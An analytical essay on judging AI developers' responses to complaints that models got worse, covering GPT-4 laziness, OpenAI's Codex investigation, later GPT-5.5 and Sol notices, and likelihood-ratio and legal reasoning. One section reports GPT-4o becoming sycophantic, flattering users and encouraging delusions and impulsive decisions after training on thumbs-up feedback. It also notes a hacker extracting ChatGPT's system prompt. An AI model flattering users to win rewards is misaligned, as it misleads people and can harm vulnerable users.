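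The developer of Aider, an open-source programming assistant, had already made that comparison. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks in which the model had to move a piece of code within a large file, without replacing any of it with a comment such as "add logic here". The June version passed 26% of the tasks and the November preview passed 20%. That is a difference of about five tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

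That comparison is unfair to the June version, though, because 28% of the files were too long for it to read. It passed about 23 of the 64 tasks it could attempt, or 36%. The November preview passed about 18 tasks in total, so it passed at most 28% of those 64. The June version was therefore at least eight points ahead on the tasks both could attempt, but with so few tasks the gap may be luck. This gives some support to the users' claim but doesn't settle it.

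Aider also found that asking the November preview to write its edits in a standard format that programmers use for listing changes raised its score from 20% to 61%, so the model was able to do most of the work it had been leaving out. One person had replied to OpenAI's December post that telling ChatGPT "I have no fingers" made it write everything out. Aider tried a version of this popular remedy, with a prompt that claimed the user was blind and had no hands and offered a $2,000 tip, but the score went down.

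It's unclear whether OpenAI's fix worked. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in early February that ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). But a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor, cites a later Aider test in which the January model did worse than the model it was meant to improve on.

### Four days in April 2025

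OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) describes more serious reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive plans.

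OpenAI decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) accepts that the update made the model "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes this to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) adds dates and a fuller explanation. It also describes a more serious fault, in which the model encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions as well as flattering them.

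OpenAI proposed that the cause lay in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes several responses, software scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines reward signals such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether people like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

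Suppose that an honest answer to a bad business plan scores 0.9 on the original signals and 0.4 on the new one, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the new signal has a weight of w, the totals are

honest = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w
flattering = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w

When thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have no weight (w = 0), the honest answer scores 0.9 and the flattering one 0.7. Once w passes about 0.29, the flattering answer scores higher, and training starts to push the model towards it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a useful signal could lead training to reward flattery without anyone intending it. OpenAI's explanation was similar. It believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and didn't publish an experiment that removed each change in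 turn.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. This test was a poor check on flattery because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model that had learned from that feedback to flatter people would also do well in the test.

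Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the other results, and later called this "the wrong call". It also said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI's published account understates how specific the warning was.

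OpenAI also wrote that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. But Altman had posted on Friday that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and improved "both intelligence and personality". Presumably OpenAI meant that it had not explained the changes properly, since it admitted that its release notes lacked detail.

Outsiders could check very little of this, since only OpenAI could examine the reward signals it blamed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that might have caused the flattery. OpenAI confirmed that it had edited the prompt, but said the edit was a temporary fix for the flattery.

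### Why OpenAI could confirm one case so quickly

| | Summer 2023 | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known update | June 13, with an automatic switch on June 27 | November 11 | April 24–25 |
| Did OpenAI accept that quality had fallen? | No, then possibly on "some tasks" | Possibly for some prompts | Yes |
| Cause given | None | None | Reward signals, as an early assessment |
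| Remedy | Kept the March version in the API | New preview in January | Restored the previous version |

The April 2025 complaints began as soon as OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could run the same prompts through both and restore the old one without first finding the cause. In December 2023, many users noticed the problem weeks after the last update, so there was no obvious before and after to compare. OpenAI could still have compared its June and November models, as Aider did, but it published no such comparison.

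In the summer of 2023, the March version of GPT-4 was still available, and Chen and colleagues had shown large differences between it and the June version. This didn't settle whether the model had got worse, because OpenAI looked at a wide range of measurements and saw improvement, while users looked at their own prompts. In 2025 both sides had a common standard in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the updated model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted for it. Without the Model Spec, OpenAI could have pointed to its A/B test and said that users preferred the new version.

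In its two accounts, OpenAI confirmed a problem only with the April update it rolled back, and described the version it restored as more balanced. But Altman had written, in a post that Willison quotes, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, which dated from late March. OpenAI kept that version because going back to an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Someone who complained in early May that ChatGPT was still too flattering may therefore have been right, even though OpenAI had truthfully announced that the April update was gone.

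## Partial findings, short notices and unanswered complaints

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days because the complaints pointed to one release. Complaints about Codex, its programming agent, were harder to trace to a cause. They increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for the agent, but staff had noticed nothing unusual in their own use and the main product metrics looked normal. The company still assigned some of its best engineers full-time to look for a cause. It announced a plan on October 24 and published its findings a week later. Its answers to complaints in 2026 were much shorter.

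### How OpenAI searched for a fault in Codex

The engineers began by improving the way users report problems. A new version of Codex, released the day after the announcement, let people mark a session as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a comment. Tibo explains that the engineers could then trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that produced it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

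Tracing bad-result reports to the machines that handled the sessions can expose a fault that hardly affects the average. Suppose older machines handle 10% of sessions and work as well as the others. Of 500 bad-result reports, about 50 should come from those machines, give or take 13. If 80 did, the engineers would have good reason to test them. Good-result reports are useful here too, because they can help show whether users of those machines send more feedback of every kind.

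OpenAI also moved all its employees to the public setup. Anthropic promised a similar change six months later, after its internal experiments had helped hide the Claude Code bug.

The engineers then audited and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that let a company turn a change on for some users and off for others. Sixty flags allow more than a quintillion combinations, too many to test. OpenAI was removing another 80. This made the system easier to understand, but if one of those flags had been making Codex worse, removing it might have ended the problem without anyone learning the cause. OpenAI didn't publish what the flags controlled.

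For the rest of the week, a small team did nothing but propose possible causes and test them one by one.

### Several small problems

| Finding | Extent OpenAI gave | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware gave slightly worse results | None | Removed the hardware |
| Accuracy fell with repeated compaction | A rising share of sessions used it | Changed the summaries and added a warning |
| A sampling bug made the model switch languages | Under 0.25% of sessions | Began preparing a fix for release within days |
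| After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted and recreated the file | "Some reports" | Planned limits on risky edits |
| The model retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | "A few" sessions | Planned to improve future models |

The evidence against the older hardware came from direct tests of each type of hardware and from statistical models. The engineers built the models to predict whether people would keep using Codex from one hour to the next, based on hardware, software version, subscription, time of day and other details. Continued use is an indirect measure of quality, since people also stop when they have finished their work, but the results gave some support to the direct tests.

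Codex compacts long conversations by replacing them with summaries, and loses information each time. If every summary kept 90% of the important details, and each later summary was based on the one before, about 66% would remain after four. OpenAI changed Codex to avoid summarizing summaries and advised users to start new conversations when they could.

It's unclear why compaction had become more common. OpenAI also reported that tokens per session had held fairly steady, which would normally keep compaction steady too. Perhaps more people had installed versions that compacted automatically, or descriptions of external tools were taking up more of the model's context window.

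The sampling bug was in software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output fits a required format. It led the model into token sequences unlike those it had learned from. In OpenAI's example, an explanation of some code starts in English and ends in Korean. If the bug affected 0.25% of sessions at random, someone who ran 100 sessions would have about a 22% chance of encountering it. The language switch resembles the stray characters that Claude had produced two months earlier. OpenAI's account confirms a specific complaint and gives its cause and an upper limit on its extent.

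The finding about time limits may explain why users reported that tasks took much longer than they expected, while OpenAI measured an improvement in its response times. If Codex runs a test that hangs, waits one minute, tries again and waits five, the user loses six minutes even though the model responded promptly every time.

### What OpenAI ruled out

The engineers ran evaluations on the systems that served customers. They compared every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline. Version 0.45 did equally well on several tests with about 10% fewer tokens. They also concluded that neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had contributed to a regression, and that errors in choosing the working folder had not become more common.

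The engineers also investigated the Responses API, the software that passes requests to the model and interprets its output, as a possible cause. They reviewed more than 100 changes to its code and related libraries, and compared the exact tokens that versions from different months had sent to the model. The only difference they reported was the two extra newline characters, which they judged harmless.

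These results narrow the search, but OpenAI didn't publish its scores, margins of error or numbers of runs. A test with 500 runs on each side could easily miss a three-point drop, so a reader can't tell how small a regression the engineers would have detected. Comparing program versions also can't show whether the servers gave better answers in September, because an old copy of Codex presumably connects to today's servers. OpenAI says it runs evaluations continuously, so it probably had scores from both months, but it didn't release a comparison of them.

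### Why believers and sceptics could both cite the report

OpenAI's report can be cited both for and against the claim that Codex got worse. OpenAI's main conclusion was that it had found no "conclusive large issue" to explain a steady decline, and it noted that users were connecting more tools to Codex, which tends to make it work less well. But OpenAI had also removed inferior hardware, found a bug that garbled answers and acknowledged that a feature it had introduced could reduce accuracy.

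Each side would be quoting accurately, but the findings differ greatly in how much they could explain. Even if the sampling bug made every session it affected fail, it would lower the overall success rate by at most 0.25 percentage points. If the older hardware served 10% of sessions and those sessions succeeded three points less often, the rate would fall by another 0.3 points. Compaction could have a larger effect. If the share of sessions that used it rose by 20 percentage points and those sessions succeeded 10 points less often, the rate would fall by two points. OpenAI published no such figures for hardware or compaction, so those two estimates are only illustrations, but they suggest that compaction was the most likely of the three to affect many people.

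Even then, compaction may not have left users worse off. Without it, someone who filled the context window had to start a new session and explain the task again. A fair test would compare a compacted session with a restarted one, not with a short conversation that never needed a summary.

The report therefore confirms some particular complaints and leaves the general complaint open. OpenAI attributed users' experience to a combination of changing behaviour and small faults, and did not say users had imagined the decline. It also created a permanent team to monitor how well Codex works in practice.

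### Two unnamed faults in GPT-5.5

In May 2026, users complained that GPT-5.5 had got worse in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and posts as Tibo, replied on X on May 15 that his team was investigating. "We don't have anything conclusive yet and systems are healthy," he wrote. Altman (2026) shared the post and praised the team for taking such reports seriously, even when it turned out that a user "got used to the current level of magic".

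This time, according to AI Scroll, Sottiaux announced on May 16 that his team had repaired two faults, and he dated the drop in GPT-5.5's capability in Codex to roughly the previous 48 hours. He promised to reset usage limits that evening, and six hours later said the service was "stable and recovered". AI Scroll's summary dates the admission to May 15, but Sottiaux had no conclusive finding that day. The later date also fits Codex Resets, an independent log of his announcements, which links to an X post whose identifier encodes the time 17:51 UTC on May 16.

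Sottiaux referred to "this degradation" as a fact, so his post confirms complaints that GPT-5.5 had become less capable in Codex on those two days. He wrote only that the two faults "could explain" it, which leaves open whether they were responsible. He didn't describe the faults or say how many people they affected, and AI Scroll reports that no postmortem followed.

AI Scroll nevertheless concludes that OpenAI, like Anthropic that April, had traced the fault to the product and ruled out the model and the servers. That goes beyond what Sottiaux wrote. He said the decline appeared in Codex, but a fault in the servers behind Codex would appear there too. His earlier remark about healthy systems doesn't rule out a server fault, since a server can respond on time and without errors while producing worse answers.

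Complaints continued after the fix. AI Scroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* describes a new wave of them on Reddit on May 21 and 22. Some users had also lost certain reasoning settings that others still had, so two people who thought they were using the same product could have been using different levels of reasoning effort.

The OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* shows how little a short acknowledgement can settle. The original poster said that medium effort used to be enough for small changes to an app's interface, but now even the highest setting made sloppy mistakes. Support replied that OpenAI had recently released a fix. Someone asked when, and whether the fix was on the servers, because there had been no new version of the program. Support did not answer, and after more complaints it asked people to send session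 identifiers privately.

Users in the thread described different problems. Several said that Codex got stuck or ran very slowly, while others cared only about accuracy. One reported that it was faster than ever, with "no degradation at all". The original poster later asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review GPT-5.5's work and took its criticisms as support for the complaint. But the mistakes that a newer competitor found in GPT-5.5's code don't show that GPT-5.5 used to make fewer.

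One outsider did compare the model with its earlier self. *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* gives results for the same 21 coding tasks on May 5 and May 18, both at high effort:

| Measure | May 5 | May 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Equivalent to the human solution | 14 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Passed code review | 8 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Average code-review score | 2.70 | 2.86 |
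| Average time per task | 558 seconds | 611 seconds |
| Input tokens, all tasks | 126.9 million | 153.2 million |

The pass rates fell slightly and the average review score rose, as one would expect from chance. But with so few tasks, the margin of error on the change in the test pass rate is about 20 points, or somewhat less because both runs used the same tasks, so a serious decline could have gone undetected. The second run was also two days after OpenAI's fix, so it doesn't measure how GPT-5.5 performed while the faults were active. At most, it is weak evidence against a large decline that lasted beyond the fix.

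The 21% rise in input tokens may be worth a closer look, since users were also complaining that their allowances ran out too quickly. But a few unusually long attempts could have caused the rise, and the cost per task went up by only nine cents.

### "No nerfing" and GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged a change to its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but denied weakening the product. A user called Lentils had reported that Sol's "juice" values, the internal numbers that set how much it thinks, were far lower than on release day. Sottiaux replied with a list of updates headed "No nerfing, only good stuff!", which thezvi quotes in full in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*.

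One item on the list partly supported Lentils. OpenAI had been investigating why Sol used up customers' allowances so quickly, and had run experiments that changed Sol's reasoning effort. Sottiaux said the company had reversed the experiments, but he didn't say whether they had raised or lowered the effort, how long they lasted or which customers they included.

thezvi gives a different explanation, that Sol had spent its first few days thinking one level harder than its setting indicated. If so, Lentils could have been right that Sol now thought less, while OpenAI could truthfully say that it had only restored the intended level. Customers who liked the model on release day would still have lost something. It would also make benchmark scores from those days misleading, because they measured a higher effort setting than the one on the label.

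OpenAI also reduced the amount of text Sol could hold in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, the same as for GPT-5.5, because the larger limit had cost users more than the company intended. Sottiaux presented this as an improvement and planned to bring the larger limit back. But a smaller limit means that sessions are compacted into summaries more often, and OpenAI had linked compaction to lower accuracy in its own 2025 tests. A million-token session would need about three summaries instead of two. The change would help users with short tasks but might worsen results in very long sessions.

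### Status notices about GPT-6.1 Sol

GPT-6.1 Sol came out at the end of September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises it as nearly as intelligent as the company's top model, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price. Within a month, OpenAI had posted at least two notices about Sol's performance.

Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) reproduces the earlier notice, from October 13. At 08:10 UTC, OpenAI announced that it was investigating an issue. Eight minutes later it added the words "Degraded performance on GPT 6.1 Sol Codex and Work mode" and a list of five affected services, including the Codex website and command-line program. It didn't describe what users might notice.

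Eighteen minutes after that update, a Chinese financial news site reported it under a headline that translates as "OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol's performance in Codex and Work mode has declined" (每经网's *OpenAI称GPT-6.1 Sol Codex及Work模式性能下降，正排查问题* (2026)). A reader could easily take the headline to mean that the model had become less intelligent.

But "degraded performance" is also a standard label on OpenAI's status page. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on model gpt-5.5 in codex* (2026) has the same label, although its title describes failed requests. The October 13 notice could refer to slow answers, failed requests or bad answers, so it doesn't confirm that the model's answers got worse.

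OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on October 27, has a more specific title, which appears to concern the model itself. In the text, however, OpenAI reports only a "potential issue" and says it is checking how users are affected, which does not confirm the decline stated in the title. The notice lists three parts of the API but not Codex or ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not say whether it had checked those two.

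This opening notice doesn't give a symptom, cause, start time or estimate of how many requests were affected. Those omissions matter most to customers of the Batch service, which processes large sets of requests in the background. For example, a company that had used it that morning to classify 100,000 documents would need to redo part of the job if the answers were wrong, but not if the service was merely slow. To redo the right part, it would need to know when the fault began and ended.

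An engineer who has just noticed a problem can't be expected to know all this, so a first notice with few details is reasonable. The later updates matter more. It is unclear how OpenAI resolved the October 27 incident or what the outcome of the October 13 incident was. Neither has an established cause or a confirmed loss of quality.

Even a resolved notice may add very little information. OpenAI closed the GPT-5.5 incident of April 24 after about 50 minutes with the sentence "All impacted services have now fully recovered." It gave more detail in a notice about Codex allowances running out too fast. In two sentences, OpenAI explained that its fraud-prevention systems had wrongly limited certain accounts and that the impact appeared small. Affected customers could compare that cause with their own experience.

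### GPT-6 Astra and an app update

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, first to a limited group of organisations and then more widely. By September 15, Chinese technology news was reporting that early praise had given way to complaints that the model had become less intelligent. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reports in its headline that OpenAI had started fixing the problem.

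The article contains no statement from OpenAI to that effect. Its evidence is that the company released version 26.908.70816 of its ChatGPT and Codex app that day, and that some users found it helped a little. An app update can change the default settings or the instructions that reach the model, so it could have fixed a real fault. But companies often update their apps, and users who expect an improvement may see one by chance. If the version number encodes a date, as it seems to, OpenAI had prepared this version by September 8, a week before the article. OpenAI is not known to have confirmed or denied the problem.

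快科技 also reports that users writing in Chinese believed they were affected most and that OpenAI was sending many of their requests to a cheaper model. Outsiders could partly test this claim. The article recommends a website that gives users three random challenges to put to the model and then analyses the answers. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random digit, for example, a model might choose 7 far more often than 3, and such habits can help identify it.

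Such a test could reveal a substituted model, but it would need many answers and a reliable sample from the real Astra. Three challenges are probably too few, and a change in reasoning effort or the system prompt might also alter the pattern. A positive result wouldn't show who made the substitution either. OpenAI has long declined to serve mainland China, so many people there connect through resellers, who could save money by sending requests to a cheaper model themselves. The article blames a shortage of computing power but offers no measurements to support this.

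### Gemini and the reader poll

The complaints about Google's Gemini in autumn 2026 are even harder to assess because they don't concern one model or date. Reddit users described misunderstandings, worse answers and little difference between the paid plans. Walker reports that in Android Authority's poll, just under 20% of voters said Gemini had not got worse, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% didn't use it. Among voters who did use it, just under 65% thought it had got worse.

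These figures and the 60% who said yes add up to about 100%, so the poll evidently had no separate answer for people who thought Gemini had improved. A bigger problem is that readers chose whether to vote. Suppose only 30% of the site's Gemini users thought it had got worse, but they were four times as likely to vote as everyone else. They would still cast about 63% of the votes, however many people took part.

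The comments don't identify a common fault either. One reader last thought Gemini was good in December 2025 and was unhappy with it as a phone assistant. Another estimated that its answers had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five" and blamed a cut in computing power. Anyone who had saved old conversations could repeat the same questions and easily compare at least the length of the answers.

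Walker's article includes no reply from Google and no indication of whether the site asked for one. It is unclear whether Google has answered these complaints elsewhere. Google's case therefore differs from those of xAI and Fireworks AI, which did not answer researchers' direct questions, and from that of OpenAI in July 2023, when an executive publicly denied that GPT-4 had got worse.

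## How much an acknowledgement, a denial or silence proves

A company's response to a complaint is evidence only to the extent that the company would have responded differently if the complaint were false. A developer that denies everything gives readers no information by denying one thing more. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(response, if quality fell) / P(response, if quality did not fall)

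A ratio above 1 supports the complaint, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. To update a belief, a reader multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts out 30% sure that a reported regression is real. If it is real, the developer acknowledges it with a probability of 0.40, denies it with a probability of 0.20 and stays silent with a probability of 0.40. If it isn't real, those probabilities are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.48. Out of 1,000 such complaints, one would expect:

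| Response | True complaints | False complaints | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 120 | 14 | 20 | 90% |
| Denial | 60 | 350 | 0.4 | 15% |
| Silence | 120 | 336 | 0.83 | 26% |

A developer's acknowledgement triples the reader's belief that the model got worse, a denial halves it, and silence barely changes it. Even after a denial, about one complaint in seven is true.

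The 90% figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers rarely acknowledge regressions that didn't happen. If they did so for 10% of false complaints instead of 2%, an acknowledgement would raise belief only to 63%. Vague statements are closer to the 10% case, because a company can say that it has "heard all your feedback", as OpenAI did in December 2023, without accepting that anything is wrong. The result also depends on the reader's initial belief. Even at the 2% rate, an acknowledgement would bring a reader who started at 5% only to 51%.

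The ratio of 20 also applies only if the developer acknowledges the drop people reported. On September 9, 2025, users of Claude Opus 4.1 learned only that Anthropic had fixed bugs in other models. If Anthropic was twice as likely to say this when Opus 4.1 had a fault as when it didn't, users who had put the chance of a fault at 30% should have raised it to 46%.

### When a denial is worth almost nothing

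A denial is weak evidence if the developer would have issued it whether or not the complaint was true. If a developer denied 48% of true complaints and 50% of false ones, a denial would lower a reader's belief that a complaint is true from 30% to 29%.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a company tests every complaint, denies it whenever the test finds no drop, and gets a false alarm 5% of the time. The value of its denial then depends on how good the test is:

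| Chance that the test catches a real drop | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Belief after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 18% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 8% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 2% |

For most of August 2025, Anthropic was misrouting so few requests that an ordinary benchmark had almost no chance of detecting the problem. A denial of the complaints based on such a benchmark would have been sincere, but readers should have ignored it. In spring 2026, Anthropic again found that neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the faults at first.

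Most denials include too little detail to place in the table. When Peter Welinder wrote in July 2023 that OpenAI hadn't made GPT-4 "dumber", he gave no test results. OpenAI's 2025 Codex investigation was far more thorough, but the company left out the number of runs.

### Statements against interest

American courts face a similar problem when a witness repeats what someone else said outside court. They normally exclude this evidence, called hearsay, because the original speaker may have been lying or mistaken and the other side can't cross-examine them. One exception, Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers statements so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. A customer who sued Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't need this exception, because another rule lets them use the company's own statements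 against it. But the reasoning behind the exception applies to any confession.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far that reasoning goes. A deputy sheriff had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told a federal agent that he knew about the cocaine and was carrying it for Fredel Williamson. He then refused to testify at Williamson's trial, and the judge let the agent repeat Harris's statements.

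The Supreme Court ruled that the exception covers only remarks that individually damage the speaker. Harris gave up his only plausible defence when he said he knew about the cocaine, but he may have named Williamson as the owner in the hope of a shorter sentence. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris had already done this when he told the agent that he got the drugs from a Cuban man and was supposed to leave them in a dumpster, a story he later admitted he had made up.

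Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded even Harris's admissions about himself, because police had already caught him with the cocaine. He had little to lose by confessing and could use the confession to shift the blame.

A developer's report on a regression also mixes damaging admissions with self-serving claims, so each claim in it needs its own likelihood ratio. The report may contain six: that something changed, that quality fell, what the cause was, how extensive the problem was, that it was fixed, and that it was unintentional.

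### Weighing the six claims

The claim that something changed is often free. Nebius told researchers that it makes changes regularly, and few customers would hold that against it.

A developer risks much more by admitting that quality fell, because customers may cancel and rivals can exploit the admission. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes OpenAI courting developers who were frustrated with Claude and presenting itself as the steadier choice.

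An admission is most convincing when the company could have kept the fault secret. Outsiders had noticed in spring 2026 that Claude Code was forgetful, but they had not identified the bug that was deleting its reasoning. Anthropic had already fixed the bug and could have said nothing about it. When OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o was too flattering, users had already shown this with their own conversations. Like Harris, OpenAI could hardly have denied what everyone had seen. Its confirmation added little to what people already knew, except about the cause.

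A company has more freedom in what it says about a cause. It can blame an accident instead of a decision, or pick the least embarrassing of several faults. It can also be mistaken, because an engineer may sincerely blame the wrong fault. The committee notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as what to consider in judging a witness, and a reluctance to harm oneself doesn't guarantee that any of them is accurate. OpenAI called its explanation of the flattery an "early assessment", and Thibault Sottiaux wrote only that two faults "could explain" the drop in GPT-5.5. Cautious statements like these are easier to believe, but they commit the company to less.

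A company gains by understating the extent of a problem, so figures that make the problem look large are more credible than figures that make it look small. Anthropic had nothing to gain by disclosing that 30% of Claude Code users had encountered the misrouting of 2025. But it had an interest in writing, in April 2026, that it could "immediately confirm" that its API was unaffected. It gave no test results to support this claim, and the year before it had needed weeks to find faults that did affect the API. It may have had good evidence, such as a record showing that all three changes were confined to its own products, but it didn't publish any.

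Insiders and outsiders can report very different sizes of decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His team had tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic gave a figure for only one drop, which was 3% on one evaluation, from one of the three changes. The two numbers measure different things, and neither side published enough to show which was closer to the typical customer's experience.

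A company's announcement of a repair doesn't show that it found every fault, because the company wants its customers back and would make the same announcement if it had found only one. Anthropic announced a repair on August 29, 2025, while two other faults were still active.

The claim that nobody intended the drop proves the least. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer knowingly made its model worse. If asked, perhaps 95% of developers that had not done this would deny it, and so would perhaps 80% of those that had. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so a denial lowers the reader's suspicion only from 10% to 8.6%. Anthropic's sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models" is therefore almost no evidence by itself, even if it is true.

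Some details look neutral but can hurt whoever discloses them. O'Connor's example is the statement "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment", which isn't a confession to any crime but could lead the police to the murder weapon. Similarly, a start date or version number lets customers find the work that the fault may have spoiled and decide whether to ask for a refund.

### When a repair is not an admission

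Companies sometimes fix a problem without acknowledging it, and users often treat the fix as an admission. In September 2026, for example, Chinese technology news sites took an app update as a sign that OpenAI was fixing GPT-6 Astra.

American law is more cautious. Under Rule 407, a person injured by a product can't use the maker's later repairs to prove that the maker was negligent or that the product was defective. They can use the repairs for certain other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the maker disputes it. The drafting committee gave two reasons for the rule. One, which the study site Crushendo quotes from the committee's note, is that a repair isn't really an admission, because it is equally consistent with an accident or with carelessness by the injured person. This amounts to giving a repair a likelihood ratio close to 1. The other, described in the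 law firm Phillips, Hunt & Walker's *Fed. R. Evid. 407*, is that people should be able to make repairs without fear that a court will treat the repairs as a confession.

That second reason concerns public policy and needn't stop a private reader from drawing conclusions. But the first applies fully to software that changes every few days. If a developer releases an update in 95% of weeks when its product has a fault and in 90% of weeks when it doesn't, an update has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 as evidence of a fault.

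A rollback is stronger evidence, because companies don't often undo their own work, but it isn't proof. In September 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic reversed a change to how Sonnet 4 chose tokens, although its engineers hadn't been able to reproduce the bug in that model. The rollback therefore didn't confirm that Sonnet 4 had the bug.

### Why silence is hard to read

In the worked example, silence slightly lowers belief that the model got worse, from 30% to 26%. Many users instead take silence as a sign that it did get worse, because they think a company with nothing to hide would say so. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* formalized this intuition. Both papers studied sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it. These sellers may keep quiet but can't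 get away with lying.

Suppose a developer's product has lost 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points on a benchmark, each with equal probability, and the developer knows the loss and can prove it at no cost. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume an average loss of 2 points, so a developer that had lost 0 or 1 would do better to publish. Customers would then know that a silent developer had lost 2, 3 or 4 points, an average of 3, so a developer that had lost 2 would publish too. The average loss among silent developers would then be 3.5, so a developer that had lost 3 would also publish. Only a developer that had lost 4 points would stay silent, so customers would be right to assume that a silent developer had lost 4.

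Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on customers being certain that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops that assumption. In its model, a manager may or may not have learned something about the company's value, and investors can't tell which. A manager who has learned nothing can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news, and the unravelling stops partway.

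A simple version of Dye's idea applies to regressions. Let k be the probability that the developer has checked the complaint and can prove what it found. If it finds no drop, it publishes the proof. If it finds one, it says nothing. If it hasn't checked, it also says nothing. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

LR = 1 / (1 − k)

If belief again starts at 30%, silence raises it to 32% when k is 10%, 46% when k is 50%, and 81% when k is 90%. When k is 100%, silence proves the regression, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's theory.

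Silence is mildly reassuring in the first example and a sign of a fault in the second, because the two make different assumptions about who speaks. In the first, developers with a real fault often admit it. In the second, they never do, and developers with good news always announce it. AI companies don't fit either description well. They have admitted several serious faults, so silence can't always mean a fault. But they have no easy way to prove good news, since none of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets outsiders verify which model is answering them. A developer that found nothing wrong could publish test scores, but customers would have to take its word for those too.

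Time also affects k. In the first days after a complaint, the developer probably hasn't finished looking, so its silence means very little. After two months of widespread complaints, it has probably looked, and a reader may reasonably wonder why it hasn't reported what it found.

A disagreement over Anthropic's finances in October 2026 raised the same question. Anthropic's S-1, the draft prospectus for its share sale, lacked third-quarter results in some places. Marcus (2026), in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, introduced the gap with the Sherlock Holmes passage in which the "curious incident" is that a dog did nothing in the night. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic couldn't have prepared full accounts in the 26 days since the quarter ended, and expected them in the next version. The two writers disagreed about whether Anthropic had finished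 figures to publish.

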